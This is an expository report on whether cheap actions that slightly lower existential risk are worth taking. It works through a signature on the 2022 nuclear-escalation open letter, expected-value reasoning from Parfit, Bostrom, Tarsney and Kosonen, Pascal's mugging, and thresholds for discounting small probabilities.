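# Small reductions in existential risk from cheap actions: expected value, many small contributions, and when they justify a norm

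## The question, the calculation and one worked case

Some actions take almost no effort or money and may slightly lower the chance of a global catastrophe. Examples include signing an open letter against nuclear threats and sending a legislator a short message about pandemic preparedness. Any single such action, if it has any effect, lowers the chance by perhaps one in ten trillion, but the potential loss is enormous. Philosophers, decision theorists and economists disagree about what a person should do when the probability of making a difference is tiny and the stakes are huge. The disagreement matters in practice because millions of people could take such actions, and groups and governments can ask them to.

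This report concerns existential catastrophes. In a review of the research, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) gives the usual definition of an existential risk as a threat of either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A collapse from which humanity never recovered would therefore count even if some people survived. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors went on to rebuild.

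Nobody can measure existential risk the way an insurer measures the risk of house fires, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. The best-known figures are the considered guesses of one person, the philosopher Toby Ord. His book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, a number that drew headlines, as Stern recounted in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023). Ord put the chance from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. Michael Aird's public database of such estimates includes Ord's warning that his numbers show only the order of magnitude, or the right power of ten.

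### The basic test

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket that pays $5,000 with probability 1 in 1,000, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5. At $1, the ticket is a good buy by this measure, although the buyer will almost certainly lose the dollar.

The same reasoning gives a simple test for a cheap action against a catastrophe. Write Δp for the amount by which the action lowers the probability of the catastrophe, V for the value that the catastrophe would destroy, and c for the cost of the action. The test is to act if

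Δp × V > c.

Rearranging the test gives a break-even point of c ÷ V, and the action is worth taking when Δp is larger than this. When V is very large, the break-even point is very small, so even a Δp of one in ten trillion can matter. Any Δp above zero is enough if c is exactly zero, but if c is small and positive, Δp must still exceed c ÷ V.

Δp has to be the absolute reduction in risk, but people often quote the relative one. If a programme cuts a risk from 20% to 18%, the absolute reduction is 2 percentage points and the relative reduction is 10%. The two figures can differ greatly when the starting risk is small. Cutting a 0.1% risk by 10% lowers the probability by only 0.01 percentage points. Anyone who guesses a relative reduction must therefore multiply it by the starting risk before applying the test, and an error in the starting risk makes Δp wrong by the same proportion.

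The cost c is an opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best other use of the time, money or attention that the action takes. A minute spent on a petition costs no money, but the person could have spent it working, resting or doing some other good. An action can therefore be better than doing nothing but worse than an alternative.

Finally, the test as stated applies to an act, meaning one person doing something once. A norm is a shared expectation that people in a group act in a certain way, maintained by teaching, habit or disapproval. A public policy is a course of action adopted by a government or other public body, often backed by law or public money. Whether Maria should sign this letter is therefore a different question from whether people in her circle should expect one another to sign such letters, or whether the ministry should run a campaign to collect signatures. The three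 options require different amounts of time, attention and money. Signing takes Maria a minute, but if her circle adopts the norm, its members will spend many minutes signing, sometimes on bad letters, and some attention on who has failed to sign.

### One signature against nuclear escalation

One real case for the test is the *Open Letter Against Reckless Nuclear Escalation and Use*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter in the autumn of 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine, when talk of nuclear strikes was in the news. The letter's signatories call for unequivocal condemnation of nuclear first use and of threats to use nuclear weapons first. They also call for condemnation of reckless escalation that brings no significant military benefit, such as attacks on nuclear reactors, and of attempts to suppress constructive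 discussion of how to avoid nuclear war. In its *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the institute told readers that adding their names "would help reduce the probability of the greatest catastrophe in human history".

One signatory tried to estimate how much signing the letter reduced existential risk in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited time and money. Reading and signing the letter had taken him about a minute, and he believed it was the most cost-effective thing he had done that week. His estimate has three inputs.

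He took the starting risk from Ord: a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war between 2021 and 2120, or 10^-3. He then supposed that the letter as a whole would remove one millionth of that risk, a relative reduction of 10^-6, if 10,000 people signed. The absolute reduction from the whole letter is then 10^-3 × 10^-6 = 10^-9, one in a billion. Divided among 10,000 signatures, it comes to

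10^-9 ÷ 10^4 = 10^-13

per signature, or one in ten trillion.

Only the first of these inputs has a published source. The author called the one-millionth a "direct intuitive guess". When a commenter objected that the result might be wrong by tens of orders of magnitude, he answered that 10^-13 could be too low by thirteen orders of magnitude at most, because no change in a probability can exceed 1. He conceded that it could be too high by far more, but only if the institute's work on the letter was practically useless, which he did not expect. He also said that he had signed two days earlier without calculating anything, that his statistics were obviously made up, and that readers should not take them too seriously. The result is best read as an illustration of how to do such a calculation.

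For scale, he compared the number with an earlier estimate of his own. In *How much donations are needed to neutralise the annual x-risk footprint*, Grilo (2022) converted Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century into a yearly risk of 0.182% and divided it by the world population of 7.87 billion. The result, about 2 × 10^-13, is the average person's yearly "footprint" of existential risk, by analogy with a carbon footprint. A signature would cancel roughly half of it. He admitted that the idea of a personal footprint has serious flaws. This one assigns the same share to a head of state with nuclear weapons as to an infant, even though their influence on the risk is very different.

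### What a chance of 10^-13 is worth

The post gives no estimate of the value at stake, so its author never completed the test. The arithmetic from here on does not come from any of the sources.

Suppose that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, and count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, with nothing for later generations. A reduction of 10^-13 then saves, in expectation,

10^-13 × 8,000,000,000 = 0.0008 lives.

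That is 0.0008 of a life. To compare it with a minute of someone's time, we need to put a price on it. One defensible price for a life is what it costs to save one by other means, since a donor who spends the money elsewhere gives up the chance to do that. GiveWell (2021), which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, publishes such figures and last updated them in November 2025. Its averages for grants from 2022 to 2024 range from $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. The expected benefit of a signature is therefore 0.0008 × $3,500 = $2.80 at the lower figure and $4.40 at the higher one.

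The $3,500 is the current price of saving a life through donations, not an estimate of what a life is worth. If giving $2.80 to a vitamin A programme saves as many lives in expectation as a signature does, then a signature is worth at most $2.80 to someone who could give to that programme instead.

Now the cost. If a minute is worth 50 cents, which corresponds to $30 an hour, the signature returns between five and six times what it costs. The break-even reduction is

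$0.50 ÷ (8,000,000,000 × $3,500) ≈ 2 × 10^-14,

or about one in fifty trillion. The estimate of 10^-13 lies above that line, so the action passes, and it does so without a single future person in the sum.

It does not pass by much. A margin of 5.6 is less than one order of magnitude, and Ord claimed no more precision than that for his 0.1%, the best-supported number in the chain. GiveWell describes its own cost-effectiveness figures, in a text it updated in September 2026, as "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. Changing one assumption at a time gives an idea of how easily the verdict turns:

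| Assumption changed | Worth of one signature | Worth ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.80 | 5.6 |
| A life costs $5,500 to save | $4.40 | 8.8 |
| Nuclear risk for the century is 0.3% | $8.40 | 17 |
| The letter removes one ten-millionth of the risk | $0.28 | 0.56 |
| Reading and signing take ten minutes | $2.80 | 0.56 |
| The letter affects one average year's risk only | $0.03 | 0.06 |

The 0.3% in the third row is the post's own estimate of extinction risk, given in a footnote. Ord's figure in the last row covers a hundred years, while the letter concerned one war. Spread evenly, 0.1% per century is about 0.001% a year. If the letter removed a millionth of one such year's risk and did not affect the other ninety-nine, each signature would lower the probability by only 10^-15, and the test would fail by a wide margin. However, 2022 was presumably riskier than an average year, and the guess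 of one millionth may already allow for the letter affecting risk only briefly. We can't settle the question using that guess because it has no derivation.

In one respect, though, the calculation understates the benefit, because it counts only existential catastrophes. A letter that made nuclear war less likely would also reduce the risk of wars that humanity would survive, and for people alive today those could matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war that kills one billion people is ten times as likely as an existential one, and that the letter cuts both risks by the same fraction. The letter then reduces the probability of the smaller war by ten times as much, and that war would kill an eighth as many people, so including it more than doubles the expected lives saved.

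The value of signing depends just as much on the alternative. Grilo estimated that donating about $1 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's long-run prospects, would cancel a person's yearly footprint of 2 × 10^-13. On that estimate, a reduction of 10^-13 costs about 50 cents. A signatory who could earn 50 cents in the same minute and give it to the fund would lower the risk by as much as by signing. Signing therefore compares well with donating to buy malaria nets, but is only as good as donating to the fund. Most people, though, are not choosing between a petition and a minute's paid work. If they would otherwise spend the minute scrolling through the news, they give up less than 50 cents' worth of value by signing, so signing is the better use of the minute.

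The author also assumed 10,000 signatures, but in September 2026 the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter showed 998, about a tenth of that number. The effect on the estimate depends on how signatures work. If each adds the same influence, the letter achieved a tenth of what the author supposed, and his figure per signature is unchanged. If the letter's effect came mainly from its existence and press coverage, his total is unchanged, and dividing it by 998 gives about 10^-12 per signature, ten times his original figure.

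That second result should make a reader suspicious because it is an average effect, the total divided by the number of contributions. A person deciding whether to sign needs the marginal effect, which is the difference one more signature makes given all the others. GiveWell illustrates the gap with an invented example about malaria nets. The first $1 million goes to the worst-affected areas and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average over the whole $3 million is about $6,700 per life, which matches neither rate, and a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000. The gap could be far wider for signatures. If a letter's influence comes from its existence and the coverage it gets, the thousandth name may add almost nothing, whatever the average is. The post's author defended his division by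 saying that, if the average influence of the signatories stays the same, more signatures make a more influential letter. That is plausible, but it shows only that the total rises with the number of names, not that each name adds the same amount.

On these figures, which their author did not take seriously, signing is narrowly worthwhile. Better figures would still leave several questions open. One is whether a person may treat a chance of one in ten trillion as zero, however much is at stake. Another is whether one name among a thousand makes any difference, since governments and newspapers may respond only to the rough size of the list. The size of the stakes is also uncertain. Counting future generations would multiply them enormously, but the author himself came to doubt that lowering the risk has such vast value, in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically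 cost-effective?* (Grilo, 2024). The letter could also do harm, as the commenter on the post thought possible. Finally, even if one signature is worth a minute, it may not follow that a community should expect its members to sign every letter of this kind.

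## The view that any positive expected value is reason enough to act

Someone who maximises expected value signs the letter whenever Δp × V is greater than c. A Δp of only one in ten trillion is not in itself an objection, because the product Δp × V already reflects how small it is. On this view every chance counts, however small, though many will turn out to be too small to justify acting.

The philosopher Derek Parfit defended this view in *Correspondence* (1981), a two-page letter to *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. He was answering the claim, made in two essays, that act utilitarians should ignore tiny chances. Act utilitarians judge each act by its expected benefits to everyone minus its expected harms. Parfit pointed out that if the essays' claim were right, they would have no reason to vote, support a revolutionary movement or contribute to many other public goods.

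His example was a US presidential election in which one candidate is better than the other. One published estimate put the chance that a single vote would make the difference at 1 in 100 million, and the country had 200 million people. The expected value of voting for the better candidate is then

(average net benefit per American × 200,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000) − cost of voting,

which is twice the average benefit minus the cost. If voting takes an hour and the hour is worth $30, voting is worthwhile as long as the better candidate's victory would bring the average American more than $15. Parfit thought he would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that an election could clear such a bar. He also warned that the chance was difficult to estimate. If it were 1 in a billion, the victory would have to be worth $150 to the average American, which is still not much for four years of government.

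The voter in this example has to care about other people, because nearly all the expected benefit goes to strangers. Her own share is $15 multiplied by 1 in 100 million, which is far less than a cent.

Parfit conceded that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But most of us, he wrote, don't believe a nuclear engineer would be irrational to worry about the same chance of killing a million people, and anyone who thinks we are wrong needs to show it. The expected number of deaths is one millionth in the first case and one in the second.

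Parfit (1984) returned to the subject in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on how individuals contribute to large outcomes, where he listed ignoring small chances as the third mistake. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, illustrates this mistake with a 0.002% chance of a million deaths, or 20 expected deaths. He argues that if an option is not worth causing 20 deaths for certain, it is not worth that chance either. Another mistake on Parfit's list is crediting each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. The forum post's 10^-13 is such a share, so someone who agrees with Parfit could reject that figure even if they accept the test.

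### Why large numbers can offset small chances

A larger electorate makes a decisive vote less likely, but it also means more people live under the winner. In a country a tenth the size, with 20 million people and a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, the two numbers again multiply to 2. This is what Parfit meant when he wrote that the large number "roughly cancels out" the smallness of the chance.

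With existential risk, the number of people in danger doesn't depend on how many people act. It is eight billion whether a letter has ten signatures or ten thousand, so nothing guarantees that the number of people will come close to offsetting the small chance of making a difference. Multiplying the two gives 2 for the vote and 1 for the engineer, but only 0.0008 for the signature. The signature passed the test only because a life is worth so much more than the minute it takes to sign.

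Another argument for multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths starts from the people at risk. Suppose a million people live near a reactor with two faults. The first will certainly kill exactly one resident, at random. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all. Each resident faces the same risk of death from either fault, so residents who consider only their own survival have no reason to want one repaired before the other. An engineer who cares about the residents one by one should then take the second fault as seriously as the first, which nobody thinks she may ignore.

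Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, calls the principle behind this reasoning Anteriority: if two options give every individual the same chances of the same outcomes, they are equally good overall. He finds the principle attractive but does not accept it, partly because it contradicts other plausible principles in gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The reactor case does not involve infinitely many outcomes, but someone who rejects the general principle needs another reason to apply it there. They could say that risking a disaster that kills a whole town is worse (or better) than one certain death, even if each resident's risk is the same.

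The claim that tiny chances matter is easier to defend than the claim that tiny benefits do. If a million people each receive a benefit too small to notice, it is at least plausible to say that nobody has benefited, although Parfit thought this mistaken. He found it implausible to say that a very tiny chance is no chance at all. The case for signing a letter against nuclear war rests on a tiny chance, since nearly every signature will change nothing but one might prevent an enormous loss.

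### Why multiply at all

Chappell's figure of 20 lives is the average number that would be saved per attempt if someone took the gamble many times. This gives insurers and health ministries a good reason to use expected values, because they face thousands of similar risks and their results will usually be close to the average.

The long-run argument is a poor reason for one person to act on a chance of 10^-13. Someone who took one such action every minute for eighty years would take about 42 million of them, and the chance that any of them made the difference would be about four in a million. Kosonen (2022), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, argues more generally that the long-run argument depends on which gambles a person faces. If the chances of winning are small enough, a person who always maximises expected value will almost certainly do worse than one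 who does not, even over a lifetime.

The more formal argument does not depend on repetition. It starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four rules for consistent preferences. First, a rational person can compare any two options. Second, if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z. Third, if she prefers X to Y, she prefers a gamble that gives X to an otherwise identical gamble that gives Y. Fourth, if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Anyone who obeys all four rules chooses as if she had given every outcome a number, its utility, and maximised expected utility. Defenders of the rules add that people who break them are open to a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves them with a sure loss.

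The rules require her to maximise the expectation of some utility, but they do not require utility to rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. Suppose that her utility is the square root of the number saved. Saving one person for certain then has a utility of 1, while a 20% chance of saving ten has an expected utility of only 0.63. She therefore prefers the certain rescue without breaking any of the four rules, even though the gamble saves two people on average. Kosonen adds that the standard version of the theorem requires utility to have an upper limit, so it cannot keep rising in proportion to the stakes.

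A defender of the view therefore also needs the moral premise that each life saved adds the same value however many others are saved. That premise is hard to deny in an ordinary rescue, because the tenth person pulled from a burning building has as much to lose as the first. Anyone who accepts it, and accepts that gambles should be ranked by their expected moral value, has to treat the 20% chance of saving ten people as twice as good as saving one for certain.

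### Adding future lives

Parfit's examples concern people who are already alive. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) applied the same kind of calculation to people who might live later. He argued that very advanced technology could let a vast population live happily across the reachable universe, and that every year of delay in getting there loses some of those lives. But he concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. If such a civilisation would last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion is therefore worth about as much as arriving a year earlier.

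In a 2013 paper that Tarsney quotes, Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, based on what he considered a conservative estimate of the stakes. That reduction is 10^-8, so his estimate implies at least 10^16 future lives.

With 10^16 lives at stake, the nuclear letter's 10^-13 reduction in risk saves 1,000 lives in expectation instead of 0.0008. At $3,500 a life, signing is worth $3.5 million, about seven million times the 50-cent value of the minute it takes. The guess about the letter's effect could now be a million times too high and signing would still be worth more than the minute.

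Tarsney works out what a dollar spent on reducing the risk from biotechnology might achieve. He starts with a forecasting study in which the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction before 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on shorter-range questions, gave 1%. He takes the lower figure and assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it. He then borrows an estimate that $250 billion of spending would cut the risk from biotechnology by at least 1%. If every dollar does equally well, one dollar lowers the probability of extinction by

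0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 ÷ 250,000,000,000 = 4 × 10^-17.

He assumes 10^17 lives are at stake, based on 10 billion lives per century for a billion years. A dollar then saves about 4 lives in expectation, or one life per 25 cents, compared with $3,500 per life for GiveWell's cheapest programme.

Nearly all of this depends on counting future lives. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same dollar saves 0.0000003 lives and a life costs about $3 million, which makes biosecurity a far worse buy than vitamin A. The two break even at about 7 trillion future lives, or some 70,000 years at 10 billion lives per century. Tarsney reports serious doubts about the figure of 10^17 future lives. Someone who maximises expected value can reply that even a 1% chance that the figure is right, with no future lives otherwise, gives 10^15 lives in expectation and a cost of $25 per life.

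Kosonen compares several causes by asking what a donor could achieve with $10,000. Spent on malaria nets, it would save 2.5 lives, at a little over $4,000 each. For asteroids, she starts with a 1 in 150 million chance that an undiscovered asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth within a century, and a 1% chance that such an impact would cause extinction. Finding all the remaining asteroids of that size would cost at most $1.2 billion, and she assumes this would cut the extinction risk by 5%. The donor pays for 1/120,000 of the search and gets credit for the same fraction of the benefit.

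Her pandemic figure uses the same $250 billion and 1% as Tarsney's calculation, but a starting risk of only 1 in 22,000. For artificial intelligence, she assumes a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of safety work would cut that chance by 1%. These are all illustrative assumptions from 2022, several taken from earlier papers, not current estimates. The last two columns of the table give the number of future lives at which each cause matches the nets, and how long humanity would have to last, on average, to produce them with 11 billion people living 80 years each.

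| Use of $10,000 | Effect | Future lives needed to match nets | Humanity's expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 2.5 lives saved | – | – |
| Asteroid detection | Extinction risk falls by 3 × 10^-17 | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |
| Pandemic prevention | Extinction risk falls by 2 × 10^-14 | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| AI safety | Catastrophe risk falls by 10^-10 | 25 billion | 265 years |

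So the view does not favour every attempt to prevent extinction. On these figures, asteroid detection has a higher expected value than malaria nets only if humanity lasts more than half a billion years. For work on AI, the threshold is less than three centuries. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the nets do better in every row, though AI safety comes fairly close at 0.8 lives.

The signatory of the nuclear letter thought that he had lowered the risk of extinction by 10^-13 in a minute. At Tarsney's rate, the same reduction would cost $2,500. At Kosonen's rate, it would cost about $50,000 through pandemic prevention, but only $10 through AI safety. Petitions may be that effective, or the spending estimates may be too pessimistic, but it seems more likely that one millionth was too high a guess for what a letter can do.

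Opportunity cost still matters when the stakes are this large. Kosonen retells a story in which a stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger says that the brewery also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to save humanity from a deadly disease. Pascal is almost sure this is a lie, but with the whole future at stake, the pint may still be worth £2. Kosonen agrees with the obvious reply that Pascal should instead give the £2 to an organisation that works on existential risk, but notes that if Pascal knows he will not do so, buying the pint may still be better than what he would otherwise do.

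The stranger also warns Pascal that he will have to spend every waking moment working out which of his actions is least likely to destroy humanity. A defender can answer that c should include the attention this takes. But with 10^17 lives at stake, an hour of thought that lowered the risk by one in 10^17 would save one life in expectation, and few people have a better use for an hour. Critics call the view fanatical because of implications like this, meaning that it lets any chance of a large enough gain, however small the chance, outweigh a sure good.

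### When an action costs nothing

For an action that is strictly costless, the case can be made without any multiplication. It needs only statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. Following Kosonen, divide the possibilities into three states, according to whether one person's action affects the catastrophe:

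| | Catastrophe either way | Catastrophe unless she acts | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| She acts at no cost | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| She acts at a small cost | Catastrophe, and she pays | No catastrophe, but she pays | No catastrophe, but she pays |
| She does nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The first and last rows have the same outcomes in the outer columns, but in the middle column the free action prevents the catastrophe. She should therefore act, whether the middle state has a probability of 10^-3 or 10^-30. This argument assumes only that the middle state is possible and that she prefers to avoid the catastrophe, so she doesn't need to estimate the number of future lives or accept expected value theory.

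Even people who would normally disregard such small probabilities can accept this. The crudest way of disregarding them conflicts with dominance, because it treats a free but negligible chance of saving a life as no better than no chance at all. But Kosonen also describes versions that use tiny chances only to break ties. A free action that almost certainly changes nothing would otherwise tie with doing nothing, so these versions favour acting.

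The first of the argument's two conditions is that the cost is exactly zero. In the second row of the table, acting has some cost, however small, in all three states, so doing nothing is better in the outer columns and acting is better only in the middle one. Neither option dominates, so she has to use Δp, V and c to weigh a probable small loss against an improbable large gain. In Kosonen's example of this structure, an asteroid is approaching and each of many defence systems has only a tiny chance of stopping it. Firing one has a small cost, so dominance doesn't settle whether to fire, even though the cost is trivial compared with the collision.

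Signing an open letter fails this condition because it takes a minute. Actions with no downside at all are rare, but they exist. For example, someone who has to tick one of two boxes to submit a form spends the same effort on either, and may have no other reason to prefer one.

The other condition is that the action does no harm in any state. Suppose there is a fourth possibility, in which the catastrophe happens only if she acts. For example, a letter might harden a government's position at the wrong moment. Acting is then better in one state and worse in another, so neither option dominates, even if acting is free and the harmful state is far less likely than the helpful one.

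If the action could also cause harm, she has to compare probabilities again, although the comparison can be simple. If the action is free and the catastrophe it might cause is as bad as the one it might prevent, V cancels out. She should then act if she is more likely to prevent the catastrophe than to cause it, and she does not need to know how large either chance is. If the action costs even a few cents, she also needs to know how much more likely she is to prevent the catastrophe than to cause it.

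## The view that very small chances may be ignored

Someone who maximises expected value may have to give money to a stranger who promises to reward them by magic, though few people would do so. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Kosonen's version, a stranger asks for a small sum and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. He is almost certainly lying, but if there is even one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth, paying him brings 1,000 happy days in expectation. If his victim thinks the chance is smaller than that, the stranger can promise more days.

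One response is that bigger promises are less believable. Kosonen reports Peter Baumann's argument that the probability should fall faster than the promised reward rises. She also reports the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that a claim to control the fate of n people should lose credibility in proportion to n, because in a world of many people very few can control what happens to all the others. Kosonen answers that her mugger offers to lengthen his victim's own life, and that great influence over one's own future is less surprising than great influence over many strangers.

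She also has a darker version, in which Satan offers to toss a coin for Pascal. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan returns with the same offer. If it lands heads, he creates a thousand googolplex happy planets. The chance that any of the 20 million tosses lands heads is one in a googolplex, a number with more zeros than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pascal maximises expected value, so he accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

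Many people conclude that some chances are too small to bother about. Defenders of this view, called small-probability discounting, treat probabilities below some level as zero when they decide what to do. Tarsney notes that the view goes back at least to a letter the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714.

### Where to draw the line

The French naturalist Buffon drew the line at 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton put his own threshold at 5 × 10^-16, or one in two quadrillion. Most of the chances discussed so far lie between the two:

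| Action | Chance of making the difference | Buffon's threshold | Monton's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote in Parfit's election | 10^-8 | Ignore | Count |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 10^-10 | Ignore | Count |
| One signature on the nuclear letter | 10^-13 | Ignore | Count |
| $10,000 for pandemic prevention | 2 × 10^-14 | Ignore | Count |
| $10,000 for asteroid detection | 3 × 10^-17 | Ignore | Ignore |

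Buffon's threshold seems much too high. The chance of a fatal crash on any one car journey is well below 1 in 10,000, so a driver who applied his threshold to each journey separately would never take two seconds to put on a seat belt. The chance in the signature example is 200 times Monton's threshold, so his view would not let us ignore it.

Any exact threshold is also hard to use. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson points out that people who reject tiny chances of vast gains will sometimes need arbitrarily precise probabilities to know which option is best. The signatory's guess of 10^-13 could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so it can't show which side of a threshold the nuclear letter is on.

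There is also the question of which probability has to be small. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is above even Buffon's threshold, so the catastrophe is too likely to ignore. But one signature changes that probability only by a tiny amount. Anyone who dismisses the signature must therefore ignore tiny changes in probability, even when the outcome they affect is too likely to ignore.

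Kosonen shows how someone might ignore very small chances. The person starts with the three states from the dominance argument and leaves out the one in which her action prevents the catastrophe, if that state is improbable enough. But a catastrophe can happen in many ways. If she lists each one separately, they may all fall below her threshold, and she will then ignore even a large total risk. She therefore needs a reason to group the possibilities one way rather than another.

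Grouping them by the value of their outcomes, which is a natural choice, can lead her to pick the worse of two options. Kosonen gives the example of two space programmes that cost the same. Without either, humanity will last another billion years. The table shows how many billion years humanity lasts under each programme, depending on which of four events occurs.

| | Event 1 (3%) | Event 2 (1%) | Event 3 (1%) | Event 4 (95%) |
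|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Programme 1 is never worse than Programme 2, and it is better if event 2 occurs. Suppose that a planner ignores chances of 2% or less (far too high a threshold, but it keeps the numbers simple) and compares each programme with doing nothing. Programme 1 has a 2% chance of five billion years, which she ignores. She rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and gets an average of 1.03 billion years. Programme 2 has a 1% chance of five billion years, which she also ignores, but she counts its 4% chance of two billion years. After the same rescaling, its average is 1.04 billion. She picks Programme 2 because she ignored event 2 when she assessed Programme 1 but counted it when she assessed Programme 2.

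A more careful method, tail discounting, avoids this. It sets aside the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to a fixed total probability such as 0.01%, and takes the expected value of the rest. The mugger's thousand quadrillion days are ignored because they fall within the best 0.01%. But the signature's small reduction in the probability of catastrophe still counts in full, because a catastrophe with a probability of 0.1% is too likely to fall entirely within the worst 0.01%. Tarsney similarly argues that if extinction risk is well above the cut-off, a tail discounter is just as willing to pay for a tiny reduction as someone who maximises ordinary expected value.

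### Limits on value and limits of the mind

Another way to resist the mugger is to keep the probabilities and cap the value of outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that saving n lives has a utility of n ÷ (n + 1 billion). Saving one life then has a utility of about a billionth, saving a billion lives has a utility of a half, and no number of lives has a utility above 1. A 10^-13 chance of any rescue, however large, has an expected utility of at most 10^-13, which is a ten-thousandth of the utility of saving one life for certain. At $3,500 a life, that makes the signature worth at most 35 cents, less than the 50 cents at which the minute it takes is valued. Without the cap, and with 10^16 future lives at stake, it was worth $3.5 million. The result depends heavily on how high the cap is relative to the value of one life. If the billion in the formula becomes a trillion, the signature is worth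 more than the minute it takes, even if only people now alive count.

A ceiling on utility can also have the opposite effect. The formula above counts only the lives that one person saves, but a person's utility might depend on how well the whole world goes. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world is probably close to the ceiling already, so saving one more life adds almost nothing, while extinction would lose nearly everything. Tarsney concludes that someone with bounded utility may prefer a tiny cut in a small extinction risk to a certain rescue. Kosonen raises a different problem. If each life adds the same value to the world, a person with bounded utility will sometimes choose a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some.

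A more modest defence of ignoring small chances is that people cannot list or estimate every remote risk in an ordinary day, and trying would take attention away from larger risks. People may therefore do better overall if they disregard most small risks, even though each has some expected value. This is a claim about how to deliberate, and it is compatible with thinking that a chance of 10^-13 matters. It explains why Pascal need not constantly check whether his next action might destroy humanity. It is a weaker reason to ignore a particular letter once someone else has found it, estimated its effect and reduced the time needed to sign it to a minute.

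These views can all allow an action that costs nothing, since even people who ignore tiny chances can use them to break ties. But if the action costs a single cent, they have no tie to break, because in every state they still count, acting only makes them a cent poorer. Someone with bounded utility also takes the free action, since a better outcome still has a higher utility, and may well pay the cent.

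### If everyone ignores small chances

Kosonen's main objection is that ignoring tiny chances can end in disaster when many people do it. In her asteroid case, an asteroid will almost certainly hit unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each operator knows that their own system will almost certainly miss and that firing it costs something. If they all ignore the tiny chance of success, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

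Suppose there are a million systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. If everyone fires, the chance that they all miss is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

so they save the Earth with a probability of 63%. With three million systems the figure is 95%. If each of the million shots costs $10, the whole attempt costs $10 million and saves 5 billion lives in expectation, or one life for a fifth of a cent.

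Someone who maximises expected value would fire. Even if she is sure that everyone else will fire too, there is a 37% chance that they all miss, so her shot has about a 1 in 2.7 million chance of saving the Earth. Firing therefore saves 2,900 lives in expectation and costs $10.

Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma. If each person does better by a theory's standards, all of them together do worse by the same standards. Kosonen's defenders let the asteroid hit even though they are impartial, want the same thing and agree about ethics, whereas the bad outcome in the better-known prisoner's dilemma comes from people pursuing their own interests.

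Her companion case is about people who ignore improbable outcomes rather than improbable differences. Many asteroids are approaching, and each is very unlikely to hit, but at least one probably will. Each defence system can aim at only one asteroid. Everyone ignores the negligible risk from the asteroid assigned to them, and one hits.

Kosonen considers a revision to this view called Collective Difference-Making. Before a person ignores a small chance, she has to consider whether she and everyone else facing such choices together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. The million defenders together have a 63% chance, so none of them may ignore their own. Monton already groups one person's similar choices over time, which gives the driver a reason to wear a seat belt, since the risk from a lifetime of journeys is not negligible. Kosonen's principle extends the grouping to other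 people's choices.

It matters whether the chances are independent. Suppose that a googolplex of people meet the same mugger. Either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so the chance that anyone is rewarded is as small if they all pay as if only one does, and they may all keep their money. If each person met a different mugger, and the muggers had or lacked powers independently of one another, the chance that at least one person gained would grow with the number who paid.

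Signatures are probably somewhere in between. Unlike separate shots at an asteroid, all the signatures on a letter fail together if governments ignore open letters. In the case of the nuclear letter, 10,000 signatures together lower the risk by one in a billion on the signatory's guess, which is still far below Buffon's threshold. A supporter who accepts that threshold would have to group the letter with other work against nuclear war to reach it, and the principle gives no rule for how large the group should be.

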